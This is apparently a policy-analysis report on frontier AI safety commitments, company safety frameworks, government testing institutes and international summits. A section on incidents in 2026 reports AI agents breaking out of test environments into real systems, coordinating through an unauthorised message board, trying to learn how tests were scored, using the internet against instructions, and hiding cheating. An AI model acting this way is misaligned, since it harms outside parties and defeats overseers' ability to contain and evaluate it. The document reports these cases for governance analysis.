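OpenAI models have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but none is known to have reached the one for biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in preparation, had reached the cybersecurity threshold. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened security and paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Whether this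 satisfied the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls were adequate, and OpenAI decided both questions itself. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for release. GPT-6.2 Astra was also Critical for cybersecurity when it went on sale in November. Reaching the highest threshold thus led to tighter controls and a partial pause, but did not prevent such models from being sold.

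### Anthropic's policy and the problem of competitors

Anthropic has a different answer to the question of what to do if a rival is less careful. In early versions of its policy, it promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July 2026 version, explains that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

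Anthropic has retained some firm promises. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company will maintain at least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures.

The commitment to delay is more conditional. It applies only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only in two situations. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay one if every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic does not yet match their precautions. Anthropic says it may pause in other situations but does not promise to.

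Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve it. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because the approval has to come first.

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments makes no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added such an exception to their own policies and explained it publicly, as the Seoul text requires. The change exposes a weakness in asking each company to set its own limits. A company that stops alone bears the full commercial cost, but the danger falls only if its competitors stop too. Governments could remove this problem by agreeing on a limit and applying it to every developer.

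### The ministers' promise of shared thresholds

Governments took up the idea the next day, 22 May, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The previous day's leaders' declaration, as the Australian Department of Industry reproduces it, came from only ten countries and the EU. The wider group of ministers included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia.

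The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The same groups would help define the capabilities that could create such risks, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human oversight. The ministers also planned to share test data and jointly develop testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, some of which had agreed in Seoul to form a network.

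The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* presented this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, went further. The ministers' own wording was weaker. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away, but they did not call the thresholds "shared" or promise to adopt any. The thresholds were meant to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous without safeguards. The ministers did not undertake to stop a model that crossed one, and left the response to national frameworks and the developers.

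Chinese representatives took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but China signed neither the ministers' statement nor the leaders' declaration, although it had endorsed the Bletchley declaration. Zhipu.ai was the only one of the sixteen companies whose home government did not sign the ministers' statement. China's absence from the signatories mattered more for a future threshold than for the companies' commitments, because American developers would have little reason to accept a binding limit that did not apply to their Chinese competitors.

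The ministers' plan appears to have produced no agreed threshold, and there is no public sign that governments put detailed proposals to the Paris summit. One difficulty is that companies define similar limits differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both set a limit for models that help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI asks whether the model helps them to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets no such baseline for this threshold, and asks whether the model helps them to make or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and to use it. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not the other's. To agree on a single threshold, 27 countries and the EU would have had to settle the wording, choose the tests and decide who would judge whether a model had reached it.

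Companies had promised in paragraph II to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. The ministers cited the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but those treaties do not set how much help an AI model may give to someone trying to make such a weapon. In July 2026, Anthropic was still recommending that outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments and that countries try to harmonise their standards of evidence.

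## Whether developers kept the Seoul commitments

Two prominent signatories, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), still had no safety framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline for publishing one. This finding comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed the commitments and published frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, never signed.

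Twenty companies have signed, including the four that joined in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have a framework: the five above, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. Six have published nothing: Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

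The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI had published only a draft by then and did not publish a final version until August. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks companies' promises, reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something by then, so the watchdog was not counting only companies that had published nothing.

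Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of its published framework, while the institute's index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. The public has little evidence for any of this beyond the companies' own statements.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, which the Seoul commitments depend on. Nine companies state when they would halt a release, and eight state when they would halt development. Only six set thresholds and state both halting conditions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the signatories had published the core of what they promised, and METR checked only whether each element was present, not how strong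 it was.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the same twelve companies in much more detail. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), then weighted the criteria by importance. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

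The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They were much weaker at saying how much risk they would accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining this in terms an outsider could verify, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Nine companies scored 0% on plans to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

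These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul text, which asks for much less than a nuclear regulator would. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and that score is a better measure of what companies could reasonably do. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits, as banks do. Methods for estimating the risk from a new model are less mature, so some low scores there may reflect gaps in the science.

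The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader. Its seven reviewers consider 37 indicators in six areas, from safety testing to whistleblower protection, and grade each company in each area. The institute then averages the grades on a scale that runs up to 4.3.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
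| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No framework |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | No framework |

The overall grade is a poor guide to who kept the Seoul commitments. Z.ai got a higher grade than xAI despite breaking its promise to publish, which xAI eventually kept. Reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a safety team, and marked xAI down for, among other things, its chatbot's part in producing sexual images of real people.

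The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. Several reviewers also have strong public views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in the institute's announcement. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, which makes their work easier to challenge, but they graded a version of Anthropic's policy that predates its 2026 rewrite.

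Companies were similarly uneven in keeping their earlier promises to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on those promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, all scored at least 66%. The other ten averaged about 41%, and none scored above 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to do better.

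### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025. Google published the model card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests, 22 days later, and the card contained little about safety. Google published details on 28 April. In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, as TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). They also complained that Google had not disclosed whether the British government's institute was among the model's outside testers.

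Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the institute. But it told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. In April, a Google manager had said the safety report was missing because the release was experimental.

The Seoul text only partly supports the complaint. Companies promised to assess risks before release, and Google said it had done so. They also promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities", as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, but set no deadline for each model, so Google could report a month late without clearly breaking the commitment. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse, since the public could already use it and the commitments make no exception for experimental releases.

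xAI did worse that July. It released Grok 4 without any model card, Stelling and colleagues found, although its framework promised to share test results.

### Promises to stop, rewritten

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as a model approaches a dangerous level. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety framework drew the most criticism, partly because the company had published the first such framework and done the most to explain why companies should bind themselves in advance.

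One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

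Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The last reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. For example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost quotes a blunter statement to Business Insider, in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation.

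Ambiguous test results are the weaker reason. They make it harder to persuade other companies, but they did not stop Anthropic from taking precautions itself, and by its own account it took them whenever it was unsure. Unattainable safeguards are a stronger reason, because a promise to wait for them could have meant stopping indefinitely while competitors continued. But Anthropic had made the promise for exactly the situation in which a model's abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

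Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals and a published report on its models' risks every three to six months. It grades itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the retreat probably did not breach the Seoul text, which allows such changes if a company explains them publicly, as Anthropic did at length.

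Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks and found that both companies had weakened some wording without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version of its framework gives no figure and refers only to "historical rates". It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. But Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover manipulation and models that pursue their own aims.

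xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed some specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its February 2025 draft. Grok 4, which it released a month before the final version, scored above the draft's limits in cybersecurity. Whatever xAI's motive, the model had exceeded a published limit and the limit then disappeared.

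Anthropic has made smaller adjustments of this kind, though it listed them openly. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security standard had to guard against, the same month it first applied the safeguards at that level. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was setting the requirements that it had to meet.

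### The break-ins of July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

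Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with their tasks. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

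Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Companies test dangerous abilities before release to decide whether release is safe. In these cases, the tests affected outsiders before the companies had made that decision. Most framework promises would not have helped, because they cover safeguards on finished products. Some companies require protection during development, but the Future of Life Institute had already found internal use "under-examined" when it collected its evidence in June. OpenAI, the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use, said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of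 broad use by its own staff.

The incidents also show that developers can be wrong about their own containment. An outside inspector might have noticed that a supposedly closed test had an internet connection. Still, Anthropic's report was unflattering to its own models, and METR's investigation gave the public an outside account of OpenAI's failure. In these cases, self-assessment led to useful disclosure rather than concealment, though only after the damage had occurred.

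The agents' interest in the scoring is a problem for any tester, because if a model works out what a test rewards, its score may reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Testers can no longer assume that such suspicion left the model's behaviour unchanged, although it does not prove that the model behaved differently. In Anthropic's break-ins, models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere could behave well in the laboratory because it thinks it is being watched, but act carelessly on real systems because it thinks they are part of a test.

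### Should developers assess themselves?

The best argument for self-assessment is speed. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, before the laws that now require such documents. Anthropic says its framework led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Legislation would not have achieved this so soon. But self-assessment also let xAI remove a published limit within months.

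Developers also know their models best. They can test unfinished versions, remove safeguards to see how a model behaves without them, and search their own records after an incident. But companies acknowledge that this knowledge has limits. Even with this access, Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had passed its own thresholds, and several companies did not foresee that their models would leave the test environment.

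Developers' access to their own systems is a good reason to involve them in every assessment, but not to let them be the only judges. Outsiders can do serious work when a company opens its systems, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in and SecureBio did before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. But companies still decide when outsiders get access.

The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss after 2026. As competition grew, four leading developers weakened their promises to stop, and one openly named competition as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. However, the leading companies, which have the most money at stake, tend to score best on safety, perhaps because they attract the most attention. Developers have also restricted access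 to models they considered too dangerous for general release, including Anthropic's Mythos, so commercial pressure does not decide every case.

A company's judgement can also differ from a government's. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order cited national security. The order shows that officials were unwilling to leave the decision to the company, though it does not show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

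Companies' risk thresholds remain almost impossible to compare. In METR's December 2025 survey, Google DeepMind's framework covered models that pursue their own aims, while Meta's dealt only with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's was largely about more ordinary harms, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Even for biological weapons, G42 asked whether a model could help someone with introductory biology experience, while Google DeepMind asked whether it would increase the expected harm from groups with low to medium resources. A regulator could not tell from these documents which company was taking the greatest risk. Better drafting would help, but companies have little reason to agree on a common measure that might make their own models look worse.

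The lack of an outside check is the most serious weakness, because it makes the others difficult to detect. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and seven had no role for internal auditors. Anthropic promised a regular outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its models were safe. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also worried about developers paying their testers. METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, discloses that these companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It could do little of its work without that access, so even a careful evaluator depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

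Anthropic has since gone further than most developers with a new policy that requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances. From April 2026, a separate body of trustees can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. When Anthropic introduced the requirement in February, none of its models was capable enough to trigger it.

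## The International AI Safety Report and the government testing institutes

The first two summits also led to work outside the companies. Governments commissioned a regular scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, and set up public institutes to test models. Both have continued through changes of government in London and Washington, though neither gives anyone power over developers.

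### Who writes the Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal has chaired every edition. The British testing institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so neither a government nor a developer could veto a finding. A government does not endorse the conclusions by nominating a panel member,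 and every edition carries a disclaimer saying so.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) makes no policy recommendations and leaves policymakers to decide how to balance opportunities against risks, and how cautious to be when the evidence is unclear. Scientists can estimate a danger, but they can't settle how much of it a society should accept. The lack of recommendations probably also made it easier for governments as far apart on regulation as the EU, China and the United States to take part.

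The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated the advisory panel | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Yes |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Yes |
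| Second edition, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | No |

The same 30 countries nominated members in 2024 and 2025, and all of them except the United States, including China, did so again in 2026. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the new edition. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the text, so the project lost political support more than expertise. But most of the leading developers are American, and the US government no longer had a nominee commenting on the drafts.

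### How the writers classify risks

All three editions sort the risks into the same three categories: malicious use, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI; malfunctions, which cause harm that no user intended; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

The Safety Report classifies risks by how harm arises rather than how bad it is. Financial scams therefore appear alongside biological weapons under malicious use, and invented legal citations appear alongside loss of control under malfunctions. A reader interested only in catastrophic risk has to pick entries out of different categories. AI help with building a biological weapon is a "systemic risk" in EU law but a malicious-use risk in the Safety Report.

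The International AI Safety Report covered six systemic risks in 2025: jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition covers only jobs and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It also drops the section on bias. The narrower scope was meant to focus the report on risks at the frontier and to complement a new UN scientific panel with a broader remit.

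Bengio co-chairs the UN scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 covering seven areas, including human rights, the economy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The British government had also referred critics of Bletchley to other forums, but the Safety Report could point to a specific body that was preparing its own assessment.

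### How the findings changed

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current models posed this risk | Some ability to give instructions and solve problems; one company raised its own rating from "low" to "medium" | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that models could automate sophisticated tasks | Able to do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-linked groups actively using AI, but no report of a fully automated attack |
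| Loss of control | Broad agreement that models lacked the necessary abilities | The same, with modest progress towards those abilities | Still not capable enough, but early signs in tests |

The finding on biological weapons changed the most. The 2026 International AI Safety Report cited a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. It also discussed uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies, with small samples, had found little or no effect. A newer one, using models without safeguards, found that AI helped substantially with tasks chosen to stand in for steps towards a weapon. The report still described the growth in overall danger as very uncertain, because a would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

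That newer study came from Anthropic, and the figures on models' improving biology scores came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. So the independent review took some of its most worrying evidence from developers' assessments of their own products. It had few alternatives, because researchers who study how AI could help people develop weapons risk breaking security laws or weapons treaties, and governments classify much of the relevant data.

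The 2026 edition was soon out of date on cyberattacks. It reported that an AI system had found 77% of the flaws that competition organisers had planted in real software. It also cited a developer's account of an attacker who had automated 80–90% of the work of a break-in. It said there was no known case of AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish, but five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

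The International AI Safety Report counts a scenario as loss of control only if people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. It says this would require AI systems with the right abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an opportunity to do so. In February 2026, the report judged that models could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause such a scenario, although the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that models had evaded oversight only in rudimentary ways and in laboratory settings.

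By September, Bengio was describing agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Those incidents did not meet the Safety Report's definition, since there is no sign that the developers were unable to regain control, but they showed that such behaviour could reach real systems outside the laboratory.

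AI advances so quickly that a review of the field can be out of date by the time it is published. Bengio had to add a note to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) because OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model after the writers had finished. The model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. The team later introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions, the first two of which came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

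### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement. Neither institute can license a model, fine a company or block a release.

In a 2025 study, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks that an AI system would need to complete to copy itself without human help. The models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other tasks. Bengio and colleagues used the results in the Safety Report's chapter on loss of control, which shows that government testing can give the report evidence that does not come from a developer.

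Both institutes get access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Officials have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements provide for tests before and after release, and companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

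The British institute also depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic withheld a model from it in September 2026, and proposals to give it a legal right of access have not become law. American officials have more influence than their testing agreements give them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for time to assess it. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Developers that can expect such orders have a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary tests.

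But the public cannot easily see what such cooperation involves. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Government testing carries its own risks. In August 2026, Country News reported new breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in incidents involving the British institute. OpenAI said its agent had twice used the internet in ways its instructions prohibited. Anthropic was working with the institute to get more details.

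### What the new names meant

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

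Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names but kept testing. The British institute continued to study the dangers that Bletchley had emphasised, and the American centre added three major developers under its new name. By renaming the institutes, the governments mainly signalled to companies and voters that the institutes would not police models' output or help prepare regulation.

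Later changes in Washington matter more. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. Officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). The centre also had no permanent leader six months after a new director took over, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

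A testing body without legal powers relies on its reputation for independence and on what it publishes. If it reports privately to the White House, it may still influence a model's release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on evidence or on political instructions.

### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), planned in Seoul, first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

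The network has run three joint tests. Just before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot to find out whether different countries could test one model together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise. The institutes learned that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments might reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

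In February 2025, members tested how well two models followed safety rules in ten languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, which means an English-only test could make a model look safer than it is for much of the world. Automated graders also varied in reliability, so people still had to check the scores.

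The members turned to testing AI agents in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The testers were more interested in problems with the tests than in the models' scores, because methods for testing agents were still immature.

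These exercises helped governments measure models more consistently, but they produced no shared limit or verdict on whether any company should release a model. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not on the published participant lists for either later test. It was still a member of the network in December 2025.

That month the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and linked public trust in AI to faster adoption. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The new name describes the joint tests more accurately. It may also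 have made membership easier for a US administration that disliked the old one, though the network did not give this reason. Members have since met in Seoul and published a guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

### Influence on policy

The Safety Report has clearly influenced research planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a set of research proposals by scientists, developers and officials, draws partly on the report. But the proposals do not bind companies or governments.

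Its influence on law is harder to establish. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim edition, so the Safety Report cannot have prompted that law, though it may have affected how officials filled in the details. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full edition, helped lead one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Their involvement does not show that the Safety Report itself changed the code.

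The institutes can influence regulation more directly through the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network and also supervises developers under the AI Act. The office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A method that the network develops as a scientific exercise could therefore help a regulator enforce the law.

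Elsewhere, governments have welcomed the Safety Report but done little in response. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such attacks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. Ministers' forewords suggest how their priorities changed while the scientists' findings became more alarming. In the interim edition, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote of "vigilantly safeguarding against downside risks". In 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and help bring prosperity.

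## Paris, 2025, and New Delhi, 2026: the agenda turns to adoption and investment

When ministers met in Seoul in May 2024, they hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. They also looked forward to the full International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025. The Paris summit's closing statement mentions neither the thresholds nor the report.

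### What the Paris statement covers

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and coordination in international governance.

At the Paris summit, a group of founding members launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest, for example by sharing data and computing power. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and noted that no earlier summit had discussed AI and energy. They also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

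In a short paragraph on safety near the end of the Paris statement, governments called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They then promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only use of the word "risks" in the statement, and to continue work on transparency. At Bletchley, governments had named disinformation, cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. In Paris they left out cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with loss of control and frontier AI.

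They also asked nothing of developers, although the companies' safety frameworks were due at this summit. Mistral AI, the leading developer in the host country, was one of the companies that missed the deadline.

### The French case for a wider agenda

France and India co-chaired the summit, and their officials led its working group on governance. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group took a "broad lens" that included safety frameworks, technical standards, ethics guidelines and other public policies, so severe risk from frontier models was one subject among many.

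There was a good argument for broadening the summits, because doing so answered the campaigners who had criticised Bletchley for its narrow focus and short guest list. In Paris, participants from over 100 countries discussed jobs, human rights and market concentration, and civil society groups took part.

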